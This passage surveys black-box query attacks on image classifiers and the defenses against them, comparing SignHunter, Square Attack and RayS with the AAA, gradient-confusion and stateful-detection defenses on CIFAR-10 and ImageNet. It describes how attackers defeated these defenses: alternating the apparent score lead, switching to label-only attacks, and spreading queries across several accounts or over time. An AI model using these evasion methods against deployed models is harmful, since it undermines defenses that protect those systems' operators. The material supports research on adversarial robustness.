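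Against the AAA defense, SignHunter caused most of the accuracy loss in its first 100 queries, when it was flipping signs in large chunks. The next 2,400 queries lowered accuracy by less than three points. On an ImageNet network with ε at 4/255, accuracy after 2,500 queries was 56.8% with AAA, about the same as the 56.2% with adversarial training, but AAA avoided adversarial training's 11-point loss of accuracy on images that weren't attacked.

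An attacker who knows how the defense works can try to increase the visible lead. When Chen and colleagues gave Square Attack this rule, accuracy under the linear version of the defense fell from 81.4% to 57.3% after 100 queries. They therefore proposed a second version, in which the visible lead follows a sine-like curve, and accuracy under that version stayed at 76.4%.

Two groups broke the sine version in 2026 with nearly the same idea. The attacker reduces the visible lead until he gets stuck, then increases it until he gets stuck again, which gets him past the false peaks. With this rule, Dashtbani and colleagues raised Square Attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 45.8% to 81.4%, using an average of 2,946 queries. Fu and colleagues lowered one ImageNet network's accuracy from 61.7% to 41.5% under the sine version and from 79.9% to 17.5% under the linear version. They didn't use SignHunter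 because they found it too weak in early trials to give meaningful results. The rule changes only which flips the attacker keeps, so in principle it would work with SignHunter too.

Fu and colleagues counter the alternating attacker by making the visible lead jump between two branches, so that real progress looks like progress on one branch and a setback on the other. Across four attack rules, their worst result on the same network was 66.3%. They chose those rules themselves, though, and AAA had also survived the tests its inventors chose.

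The most recent proposal, from *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026), uses the network's own derivatives to pick returned probabilities that imply a gradient pointing away from the true one. On CIFAR-10, it cut SignHunter's success rate within 1,000 queries from 99.0% to 14.5%, compared with 32.1% under the sine version of AAA. On an ImageNet vision transformer, AAA did better, limiting SignHunter's success rate to 15.1%, compared with 21.4% under the newer defense.

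The fraction of decisions reversed has a proven lower bound. For very small random steps, the bound equals the angle between the two gradients divided by 180 degrees. That angle averaged 25 to 28 degrees on ten CIFAR-10 images, which corresponds to about 15% of decisions. The bound weakens as steps grow, so it is not very informative about flips of 2ε. The defense doesn't reduce accuracy, but it distorts the scores that honest users receive. On ImageNet the total change to the probabilities averaged 0.58, compared with 0.28 for AAA. A change of 0.58 is equivalent to moving 29% of the probability from some labels to others.

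Defences that alter only the scores leave the label unchanged, so an attacker can ignore the scores. Chen et al. and Dashtbani et al. both play this down because label-only attacks, they argue, need thousands of queries. But on Inception v3, RayS, which uses only labels, needed only about as many queries as the two 2019 attacks did with scores. Falsified scores may therefore give little protection against an attacker who switches to RayS.

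### Detecting near-duplicate queries

A defender can also try to detect the attack. The defense in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) stores a compressed description of each query and raises an alarm when new queries are too close to old ones. Sign-flipping attacks are easy to detect this way because every image they query lies in the same small box. By its 579th query on ImageNet, SignHunter changes only about 0.2% of the pixel values at a time.

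According to *Blacklight* (2020), the 2019 detector ran only on small datasets and reset itself after each alarm, so an attacker with several accounts could continue. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that Blacklight's own detector cut the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%. The 2019 work also studied "query blinding", a general strategy for evading such detectors, and Qin and colleagues note that an attacker who spaces out queries forces the defender to keep and search a long history.

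The main drawback of stateful detection is false alarms. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which resemble one another as closely as an attacker's queries do. It also notes that some label-only attacks can get past Blacklight.
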